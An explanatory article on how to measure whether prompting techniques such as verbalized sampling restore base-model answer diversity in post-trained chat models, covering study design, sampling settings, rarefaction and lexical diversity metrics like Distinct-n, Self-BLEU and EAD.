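# Measuring whether prompting restores base-model diversity in chat models

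## Base models, chat models and the loss of varied answers

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This second stage, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For most purposes a chat model is far more useful than its base model, but its answers vary less. When many people ask it the same open question in separate conversations, it tends to give the same few answers even when many good ones exist. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode of a distribution, which is its most probable value.

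Certain prompts make a chat model's answers vary again. Researchers disagree about how much of the base model's variety these prompts restore, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how it is measured.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible answers. Asking the same question twice draws two answers from that distribution, and they will look alike if a handful of answers hold most of the probability.

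Two settings change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. Temperature, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at a temperature of 2. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Applied to the original probabilities, a top-p of 0.8 would drop the third token and leave the first two at 67% and 33%.

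Sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off reproduces the model's own distribution. Most commercial services default to a lower temperature or to nucleus sampling, so *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for varied answers, treats temperature 1 as the best case for a chat model's diversity. Ordinary users probably see less variety than published experiments report.

### What post-training changes

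Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to predict good replies to sample requests. Preference training follows, using people's comparisons of pairs of replies. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

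Tulu 3, an open recipe built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, has public checkpoints from each training stage, so researchers can measure how variety changes between stages. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter versions to continue poems and scored how far the results differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, while with a plain request the SFT model scored 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. The stages may also differ in the kind of variety they affect. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) separated variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

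Why would preference training narrow the answers at all? Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame the people doing the comparing, who favour familiar-sounding text. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting. The best possible chat model then satisfies

chat(y | x) ∝ base(y | x)^γ × exp(quality(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

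Among answers of equal quality, relative probabilities after preference training depend only on the base model's probabilities and the power γ, which exceeds 1 whenever α is positive. With γ = 3, a joke that was twice as probable as another in the base model becomes eight times as probable. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but on single tokens instead of whole answers. To check the sign of α, the team examined 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked equally correct, and found that the raters still rated the more typical reply as more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. The argument covers only preference training, but in the Tulu figures about 70% of the fall in diversity came earlier, during SFT.

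### One question, one Toyota

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues print five answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to the question "What's the best car to get in 2023?" All five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people at the researchers' own institution answered the same question and named eight different cars, from a Honda Civic to a Volvo XC90. Asked to name one Fields Medal winner, GPT-4o chose Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five, while the eight people named seven different mathematicians. GPT-4o's five simulated rolls of a 20-sided die were all between 13 and 17.

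The die example is a clear failure. The car example is less clear, because a person with a settled opinion would also name the same car every time, and a user might reasonably want that from a model. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variation depends on the task, since the same spread that helps in brainstorming counts as error in a factual answer. Some of the narrowing is also deliberate. Gwern Branwen points out in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that a chat model is not supposed to act like a base model, so a crude comparison of their outputs would mostly pick up a loss that developers wanted.

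Standard tests are poorly suited to detecting unwanted loss of variety because they score each answer in isolation. If a model recommends a RAV4 five times, the fifth answer scores as well as the first. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues checked 67 benchmark papers from two recent machine-learning conferences and found that over 90% judged models on a single or best answer.

### How researchers established the gap

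*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first careful stage-by-stage study, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA and OPT models to summarise Reddit posts, then compared many summaries of the same post. For the largest OPT model, a score for varied wording fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and a score for varied meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. The two versions scored about the same across different posts, so almost all of the loss was in repeated answers to the same input. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT version reduced variety further.

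Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT. They did not test whether chat models are less varied than base models, though later authors often cite their work as showing this. On general instruction following, they saw no meaningful differences in diversity between the two methods, and suspected that their measures, designed for short outputs, worked poorly on long ones.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four chat versions of each: Tulu after SFT, Tulu after DPO, the full Tulu 3 recipe, and Meta's own Llama-Instruct. In the simplest task, they prompted each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The chat models' answers deviated from an even spread by roughly ten or more times as much as the base models' did, and Llama-Instruct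 answered "7" most of the time. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

They then had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. The opponent could see the probability of each move the model might make and chose the best reply to the most likely one. The table gives each 70-billion-parameter model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

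| Player | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the last task, human judges compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model on four everyday topics. Judges chose a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics, as their preferred poem on one, and as the most pleasant on none. This is the weakest of the three results as evidence about diversity, because there were only five poems per model on each topic and the contest identified the single most original poem rather than measuring how varied each model's poems were.

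West and Potts tested whether a higher temperature would restore variety on the integer task, using the smaller models. They raised each chat model's temperature until its next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base model's. The chat model's probabilities were still less even across the valid integers than the base model's, and much of the extra spread had gone to tokens that were not valid answers.

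### Four ways to ask

Rewording the request might restore variety when changing the sampling settings does not. Four methods of doing this recur in the research, and a request for a joke about coffee can illustrate each one.

In direct prompting, the ordinary case, someone sends "Tell me a joke about coffee" in several separate conversations and collects one joke from each. The model has no access to its other answers, so these are independent draws from one distribution. In an illustration by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, all five jokes are the same pun about a coffee that got mugged.

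With list prompting, the user asks for several answers in one reply, for example "Tell me five jokes about coffee." With in-context regeneration, the user asks for one answer at a time in a single conversation, following the first joke with "Tell me another joke about coffee." In both methods, the model's input includes the earlier jokes, so each new joke depends on them and the model can avoid repeats.

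Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling, which asks the model to list several responses and give a probability for each: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." A stricter version asks only for responses with a stated probability below some threshold, such as 0.10. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt asks for a joke, that response is one particular joke, but if it asks for a distribution of jokes, the response has to contain several and ideally resembles the spread that the base model learned. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, and they need not match the chance that it would tell each joke if asked directly.

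### Suppressed or lost

Suppose a chat model tells the same mugging joke in five separate conversations, then produces five different jokes when asked for five. Post-training made the other jokes unlikely replies to a plain request, but the model could evidently still write them, so the variety was suppressed rather than lost. If no tested prompt restores the base model's range, some of that range may be lost, though this remains uncertain because nobody can try every prompt.

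If a chat model's variety is suppressed rather than lost, users can recover it by rewording a request, even with a closed commercial model. Recovering lost variety would require access to the base model or a different way of training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the variety is suppressed, and report that verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity on the poem task. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also found that in-context regeneration draws out varied answers, but they stress that users have to extract them deliberately while the model's default distribution stays narrow. Both accounts can be right, because a prompt may draw out hidden answers without changing the default distribution.

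A chat model can score high on diversity under a new prompt without drawing on anything its base model had, so the score alone does not show that the prompt restored base-model diversity. In the integer experiment, West and Potts also asked for ten random integers in one reply, a form of list prompting. At 70 billion parameters, the full Tulu model covered the numbers more evenly than the base model, with a deviation score of 18.3 against 29.2. But ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include repeats, most often three, and the base model's lists showed the same pattern. In the chat models' lists, the most common number of repeats was zero. The chat models spread their numbers evenly by avoiding those already on the list, as people also do when they try to look random.

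The trick is easy to spot with integers because everyone knows what a fair draw looks like, but nobody has a correct distribution of coffee jokes to compare against. A diversity score for jokes might rise because the base model's range has come back, because the model is following an instruction to be different, because some of the new jokes are not funny, or because the same joke has been reworded.

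That last possibility arises because wording, meaning and usefulness to the reader can vary separately. GPT-4o phrased its five car recommendations differently, but the last four gave a buyer no new information. Similarly, Dhingra cites work in which models wrote stories that shared little vocabulary but had largely the same plot elements. Conversely, two of GPT-4o's replies about the Fields Medal open with almost identical sentences, but one names Mirzakhani and the other Terence Tao, the only difference that matters to someone who wanted a second name. A page of nonsense differs from every other answer in both wording and meaning but is useless to the reader.

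## Deciding what is compared with what

A claim that a prompt restores base-model diversity can mean that the chat model shows as much variety as the base model, that it can produce the same set of answers, or that it gives each answer the same probability as the base model does. Most diversity scores measure only the amount of variety.

Suppose a base model and a chat model each write a large number of metaphors about time, and someone counts the images they use.

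| Image for time | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 30% |
| Thief | 30% | 20% |
| Rubber band | 20% | never |
| Weaver | never | 50% |

Both models split their answers 50–30–20 among three images, so two metaphors drawn at random from the same model use different images 62% of the time. Any measure based only on how evenly the answers spread will score the models as equal. But the chat model never produces the rubber band, its most common image is one the base model never uses, and the two sets of probabilities overlap by only half. If the chat model had instead used the thief 50% of the time, the rubber band 30% and the river 20%, both models would use the same images and differ only in their probabilities.

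Two models that give outputs equal probabilities also match in the other two senses, but they can have the same amount of variety without matching in either of the others. This matters for verbalized sampling because Zhang, Yu and colleagues justify the method in terms of the base model's probabilities, but compare only amounts of variety when they report that 66.8% is retained.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in the strict sense any two models have the same set of possible answers. A practical comparison has to look at which answers turn up in a realistic number of draws. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, prompted models for a random digit and read off the probability of each one. The Olmo 3 base model gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. A version post-trained for reasoning, with its reasoning switched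 off, gave 3 a probability of 69% and 1 a probability of 0.02%, so it would answer "1" only about once in 5,000 tries.

Researchers can't list the probabilities of all possible stories, so for long answers they estimate coverage instead. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had five pairs of base and chat models write stories for 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. They used a separate model to turn each story into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. They then measured recall, the share of human stories that fell in the region occupied by a model's stories, and precision, the share of the model's stories that fell in the human region. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models, so their stories were more typical of human ones but covered less of the human range. Researchers could repeat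 the calculation with base-model stories in place of the human ones to test whether a prompted chat model covers the base model's range of answers.

### Prompting a model that cannot be asked

A base model continues documents, so given the line "Write a metaphor about time", it might write a second exercise, as if continuing a worksheet. To get a metaphor, a researcher has to write the beginning of a document in which a metaphor would naturally come next, and there are many such beginnings.

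Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models given only a writing prompt often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. They therefore added the first 20 tokens of a human-written story, with a different opening for each of the 50 stories per prompt. The chat models received the same openings, so neither side had an advantage. However, the openings added some variety to both sets of stories, which probably made the diversity gap look smaller than it is.

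Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how much the base model's prompt matters. They first had the Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 chat models answer 100 open questions, sampling 50 answers to each, and found the answers were already very similar after SFT. They left base models out of that comparison because base models need task-specific prompts, which would have confounded it, and tested them separately on one narrow task.

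The researchers used three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, to complete a metaphor about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. For each topic and type of prompt, they sampled 100 completions of up to 30 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The plain prompt for time was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The few-shot prompt gave three well-known metaphors, such as love as a battlefield, followed by the start of the target sentence. The assistant prompt added "Sure! Happy to help." before the plain prompt.

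Under the plain prompt, the metaphors for time varied and included a rubber band and a worm. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors under the assistant prompt. The table gives the most common image for each topic under that prompt.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
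| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A friendly four-word preamble made a base model answer much like a chat model on the topic of time. The effect was far weaker on other topics. The assistant prompt gave the most uniform answers in all three models, as measured by mean cosine similarity, which scores how close answers are in meaning.

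The plain prompt is harder to compare because its completions often did not take the form "nostalgia is a something". Llama, for example, described nostalgia as being "to memory what a kaleidoscope is to vision". The program that extracted the images was built for the simpler form and sometimes failed to identify the main image, so part of the apparent spread may come from the extraction. Fortier and colleagues interpret this messiness as a sign of diversity, which is fair for sentence structure but less clearly so for ideas.

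The examples in the few-shot prompt also affected the answers. With three common metaphors as examples, 82% of the metaphors for time used a river and 17% a thief. With three less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, 27% used a river and 71% were spread over 26 images other than the river and the thief. With one common, one unusual and one implausible metaphor, 64% used a river. Examples from nature shifted the answers towards mist, seeds and fog.

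### What fine-tuning added

If a base model can collapse under the right prompt, post-training may only expose a tendency the model already had. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B themselves on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format but used none of the five topics or their usual images. In the resulting model's outputs, one image was still clearly the most common for every topic except hope.

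They then added a single metaphor for each of the five topics and repeated the training with different choices of image. When the added metaphor used the image already most common for its topic, that image rose to 48–92% of answers. An image that had ranked sixth reached only 1–12%. The model did not adopt implausible food images. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, it still called time a river in 48% of its answers. Updating all the model's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, gave similar results.

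They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. The second claim is too strong for their evidence, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, since chat models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, blame fine-tuning itself, which they say neglects rare patterns in the new data and erodes knowledge from pretraining. The two accounts are compatible, because a preference can start in pretraining and still grow a good deal when one extra example reinforces it.

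Three of the five favourite answers also changed. Under the assistant prompt, Llama's base model favoured a river, a time machine, a shadow, a bridge and a light for the five topics. After the format-only fine-tuning, it favoured a river, a photograph, a shadow, a map and a compass. Two versions of a model can therefore be similarly narrow but favour different answers.

Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task and five topics, and fine-tuned only one base model, on a dataset that is tiny by commercial standards. They also did not test what happens when the whole mix of training data changes, and they did not examine the pretraining text, so it is still unknown where the preferences come from.

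### The base model's diversity is a range

These results make a statement such as "the chat model keeps two thirds of the base model's diversity" ambiguous, because retention is the chat model's score divided by the base model's, and the base model's score depends on the prompt. Suppose a base model scores 0.60 under a plain completion and 0.30 under an assistant opening, and a prompted chat model scores 0.24. The chat model's retention is 40% against the first score and 80% against the second. The 66.8% in the Tulu test is likewise relative to a single base-model score.

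Either denominator is defensible. The assistant opening gives the base model a task closer to the chat model's, but it also evokes a character with conventional tastes. That character may appear often in pretraining data, which Fortier and colleagues suggest as a reason Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the other two. The plain completion constrains the model less, but some of the diversity it adds is off-task.

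The sensible denominator is the one that makes a claim harder to establish. Researchers who argue that a prompt has restored the base model's variety should compare the chat model's outputs with those from the on-task base prompt that gives the most variety, since beating an already collapsed base model proves little. To argue that post-training destroyed variety, they should show that the chat model's outputs are less varied than even the base model's outputs with the assistant opening.

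The chat model's score depends on format too. Chat software normally wraps each request in a template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Peeperkorn's team ran the same chat models with and without the template and found less variety with it on nearly every measure. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports the same pattern in metaphors about time from fourteen models. The metaphors were mostly rivers and weavers with the template, but also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows without it. Comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model in its template therefore mixes the effects of training and format. Running the chat model on the base model's plain prompt separates the two, but this is possible only for models whose weights are public.

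### Sampling settings and the number of answers

Developers often recommend different sampling settings for a base model and its chat version. Using the same settings for both isolates the difference between the models, while using the recommended ones is closer to what people see. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran every Olmo 3 model they studied at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. Compared with the recommended settings, this lowered the base model's average diversity score by 11% for meaning and 18% for wording. An 11% lower base score raises every retention figure calculated from it by about an eighth.

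The top-p cut-off matters as well as the temperature. In Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuned model, before they added any metaphors on the five topics, the most common image accounted for 39% of answers on average at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Removing the cut-off lowered this share to 30%, and tightening top-p to 0.7 raised it to 48%. The most common images barely changed.

The number of answers drawn per prompt affects diversity scores differently. The average difference between pairs of separately drawn answers has the same expected value with 10 answers as with 100, though it is less noisy with 100. But a count of distinct answers keeps growing as long as there are rare answers left to find. An answer with a probability of 2% has a 28% chance of appearing in 16 draws, the number that Karouzos and colleagues took per prompt, and an 87% chance in 100 draws. A study that draws few samples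 per prompt can therefore miss many of the answers a model can give.

If one model has more answers than the other, the larger pool can be scaled down by a method called rarefaction, which *SPECTRUM* (2026), a paper on training models from their own outputs, uses to count distinct correct solutions. Let m be the number of answers in the pool and m_j the number that belong to the j-th distinct kind. The expected number of kinds in a random subset of b answers is

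D_b = Σ_j [1 − C(m − m_j, b) / C(m, b)],

where C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from m, and is zero when b exceeds m. The fraction is the chance that the subset misses kind j altogether. Take ten base-model answers of four kinds, which occur 5, 3, 1 and 1 times. In a subset of five, the expected number of kinds is 0.996 + 0.917 + 0.5 + 0.5, or about 2.9. A chat model that gave three kinds of answer in five attempts would look worse than the base model on the raw count of four, but it is in fact level.

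### Why five answers from one list are not five draws

The separate answers from direct prompting are independent, so the probability of getting a particular five is simply the product

P(a₁) × P(a₂) × P(a₃) × P(a₄) × P(a₅).

In a list, each item is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability becomes

P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …,

and the same holds for in-context regeneration.

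This dependence can make the answers look closer to a target distribution than the model's separate answers are. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had eleven models produce 1,000 random values from each of 15 statistical distributions, once in a single reply and once in 1,000 separate requests. They tested whether the values fitted the distribution. In single replies, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. In separate requests, ten of the eleven models passed for none. The models had evidently been using the earlier values in a single reply to correct the later ones.

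Gu and colleagues observed the correction directly when they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all of its earlier draws. Its digits from 0 to 9 became reasonably even overall, but each new digit tended to lie away from the recent ones. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Separate draws had the wrong frequencies, while draws within one reply were strongly correlated with their neighbours. West and Potts's chat models fit the same pattern, since they avoided repeats in their lists of integers.

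For open questions, avoiding repeats may be what the user wants. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) collected several solutions per school maths problem from five Qwen3 models. For the 4-billion-parameter hybrid model, 43% of phrases were distinct with separate requests, 68% with a list and 62% with in-context regeneration, and accuracy changed little. Some of the list's lead may be an artefact, since lists averaged 3.9 usable solutions against 4.8 for separate requests, and the share of distinct phrases tends to fall as text accumulates. But most of the gain looks real, because regeneration produced as many solutions as separate requests and still scored much higher.

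It is a mistake to treat the items in a list as a sample of what the model would say to different people. Suppose a chat model answers every request for five jokes with the same five different jokes. No list repeats a joke, but a thousand users would see only five jokes among them. Twenty lists of five contain a hundred jokes but only twenty independent draws, because the model starts afresh only once per list. The sampling unit is therefore the reply, and any error bar has to come from resampling whole replies.

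There are two fair ways to compare the models' diversity. Comparing one random item from each of 50 chat-model lists with 50 separate base-model answers measures the diversity a population of users would see. The item has to be random because the first one on each list may be the model's most common answer. Comparing whole lists from the chat model with whole lists from the base model, which can also continue a numbered list, measures the diversity a single user would see. Comparing one chat-model list with separate base-model answers mixes the two measures and favours the chat model.

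The number of answers requested also matters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts for one answer, two answers and all possible answers. Requesting all possible answers gave the best coverage of distinct answers, with some loss of quality.

### Averaging within prompts first

A test normally uses many prompts. One can score the answers to each prompt separately and average the scores, or pool all the answers and score them together. Pooling gives the wrong result for mode collapse because it counts differences between prompts as variety. Suppose a model has one joke for each of 50 topics and tells each joke ten times. It has no variety within any topic, but two jokes picked at random from the pooled 500 will differ 98% of the time. Pooling would have hidden almost all of the loss of diversity in Kirk and colleagues' summaries.

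Some measures need more answers than one prompt supplies, so they are computed on answers pooled across prompts. Pooled scores can disagree with scores computed within each prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues tried a sampling method that mixes the base model's probabilities into the chat model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced variety of wording within prompts but improved the pooled scores.

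Retention across several prompts can be calculated in two ways. Suppose the base model scores 0.6 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the chat model scores 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging the two retention rates, 50% and 100%, gives 75%, while dividing the chat model's average score by the base model's gives 57%. The first method weights every prompt equally, and the second gives more weight to prompts where the base model's output was more varied. The second is usually safer, because a base score near zero can make a single prompt's retention rate enormous.

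### A protocol

1. Decide whether the claim concerns the amount of variety, the set of answers or their probabilities, and write this down before sampling anything.
2. Choose several dozen open questions. For each one, prepare a plain completion, an assistant opening and at least two sets of examples for the base model. Read a sample of the outputs by hand to check that they attempt the task.
3. Run the chat model in its normal template, with direct prompting and with the prompt under test. If its weights are public, also run it on the base model's plain completion.
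4. Sample every model at temperature 1 with no cut-off, then repeat the test at the recommended settings.
5. Collect the same number of separate replies for each question and condition; 50 is a reasonable minimum. For list prompts, collect 50 separate lists and take one item at random from each. If the claim is about what one user sees, compare whole lists with base-model lists of the same length.
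6. Score each question separately, then average over questions. Use rarefaction for counts of distinct answers if the numbers of usable answers differ.
7. Report retention against every base prompt, as a range, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling questions and whole replies.

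## Measuring variety of wording

The simplest diversity scores count how often a set of answers reuses the same words and phrases. They take little compute, need no second model to judge meaning, and give the same number when recalculated with the same settings. But they measure lexical diversity, which can differ greatly from variety of ideas, as these two sets of metaphors about time show.

| Set A: one idea | Set B: five ideas |
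|---|---|
| Time is a river | Time is a thief |
| Hours flow like water | Time is a river |
| Days drift ever downstream | Time is a sculptor |
| Years run to sea | Time is a fire |
| Moments stream past us | Time is a train |

Every sentence in set A compares time to moving water, yet no word appears twice. Set B makes five different comparisons in the same sentence frame. A writer looking for a fresh metaphor would find set B more useful.

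### Distinct-n

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. A higher score means more varied wording, and a score of 1 means that no n-gram repeats. Sets A and B each contain 20 words. All 20 are different in set A, so its Distinct-1 is 20/20. Set B has only eight different words (time, is, a and the five nouns), so its Distinct-1 is 8/20. Each set also contains 15 two-word phrases. All 15 are different in set A, so its Distinct-2 is 15/15. Set B has only seven different phrases ("time is", "is a" and the five that join "a" to a noun), so its Distinct-2 is 7/15.

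Both scores rank the sets in the wrong order for variety of ideas. If set B came from a base model and set A from a prompted chat model, retention on Distinct-1 would be 250%, even though set A contains only one idea.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced the score in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to study a different problem, which was that dialogue models of the time answered all sorts of messages with "I don't know". The team pooled replies to about 2,000 Twitter conversations, so a low score meant that a model was giving the same reply to different messages. Their best method raised Distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.051 and Distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. Distinct-n is well suited to finding stock phrases, but a footnote in the paper describes an added technique that increased lexical diversity without increasing semantic diversity, as when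 a model says "I haven't a clue" as well as "I don't know".

Distinct-2 is calculated in several slightly different ways. Li and colleagues divided the number of different two-word phrases by the number of words, which would give set A 15/20 even though it repeats nothing. Most later authors divide by the total number of two-word phrases. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) join all the texts into one before counting, which adds accidental phrases such as "thief time" where one answer meets the next. This would raise set B's Distinct-2 from 0.47 to 0.58. These choices matter little for long texts but can change the result for one-line answers.

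### Self-BLEU and ROUGE-L

Other scores compare the answers with one another. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with reference translations. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) turned it into a diversity score called Self-BLEU in *Texygen*, a toolkit for testing text generators. Self-BLEU treats each answer in turn as the translation and the remaining answers as the references, then averages the results. A lower Self-BLEU means more diversity, although some authors subtract it from 1 so that a higher score means more diversity.

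For "Time is a thief" in set B, the other sentences contain three of its four words, two of its three two-word phrases and one of its two three-word phrases. Self-BLEU-3 combines these shares in a geometric mean:

(3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

The other four sentences give the same result. BLEU also penalises answers shorter than their references, but that penalty does not apply here. Set A scores zero because its sentences share no words.

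ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that two answers share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Any two sentences in set B share "time is a", which is three words out of four, so the average over pairs is 0.75. A lower score again means more diverse answers. Allowing gaps makes ROUGE-L useful for spotting templates with small insertions. "Time is a river" and "Time is a slow, patient river" share four words in order, even though the adjectives separate "a" from "river".

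| Measure | More diverse when | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | higher | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Distinct-2 | higher | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Distinct-3 | higher | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Distinct-4 | higher | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU-2 | lower | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Self-BLEU-3 | lower | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Self-BLEU-4, unsmoothed | lower | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | lower | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Set B is not ahead on any measure in the table. The two sets tie at n = 4 only because each sentence is four words long and none repeats exactly. Many programs that compute Self-BLEU-4 add a small constant to avoid zeros, and for answers this short the constant would largely determine the score.

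Phrase length matters for longer texts too. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on image captions, a standard language model had a Self-BLEU of 0.92 with phrases of up to two words and 0.41 with phrases of up to five, so a score is hard to interpret without the phrase length. Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of answers, because each extra answer is another chance to find a match. A comparison between two models therefore needs the same number of answers from each. When phrase length and number of answers are fixed, Self-BLEU is good for detecting answers to the same prompt that share long stretches of text.

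### Compression ratio

File-compression programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the size of all the answers joined together divided by their size after compression, and a lower ratio means more diversity. Shaib and colleagues describe the inverse ratio in their text, but their formula and their scores, which are mostly between 2 and 3, match the definition given here.

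Compression is fast and detects repeated strings of many lengths, with no need to choose n. ROUGE-L compares every pair of texts, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, from 1,225 for 50 answers to about 1.25 billion for 50,000. Shaib and colleagues estimated that computing pairwise scores for roughly 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours. Pairwise scores are therefore impractical for large training sets but feasible for a test with 50 answers per prompt.

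Gzip works poorly on very small sets because it adds at least 18 bytes of overhead to every file, which is more than a fifth of the length of set B. It also searches back only 32 kilobytes, or about 5,500 English words. If a model tells the same story twice with 6,000 words of other answers in between, gzip does not detect the repeat, so the order of long answers can affect the score.

Researchers can also replace every word with its part of speech and compress the labels. Set B then becomes the same line five times (noun, verb, article, noun), while set A keeps several patterns. This version is good for finding sentence structures that repeat with different words.

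### What the correction in EAD does

Longer texts repeat more words, so Distinct-n falls with length even if a model's habits stay the same. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words by the number one would expect if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

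EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

Here N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the vocabulary size. A random draw misses any given word with probability (V − 1)/V, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that the word appears at least once in C draws. A higher EAD means more diversity.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 10,000 words, the expected number of different words is about 9,063. Dividing by 9,063 instead of 10,000 raises the score by about 10%. Real text repeats words far more than this because a few words, such as "the" and "of", are so common. If 1,000 words of a model's output contain 450 different words and 10,000 words contain 2,200, Distinct-1 falls from 0.45 to 0.22 and EAD falls from 0.45 to 0.24, so most of the length effect remains.

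The correction nearly vanishes for longer phrases if V is the number of possible phrases. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates V this way, raising the vocabulary size to the power n. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so the expected number of different phrases among 10,000 is 9,999.98, and EAD-2 is almost identical to Distinct-2.

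Karouzos and colleagues set V to the size of the model's vocabulary for phrases of every length from one to five tokens. A set of 10,000 five-token phrases with no repeats would score 1.10, and they cap the final average at 1. Two papers that report "EAD" may therefore have measured different quantities.

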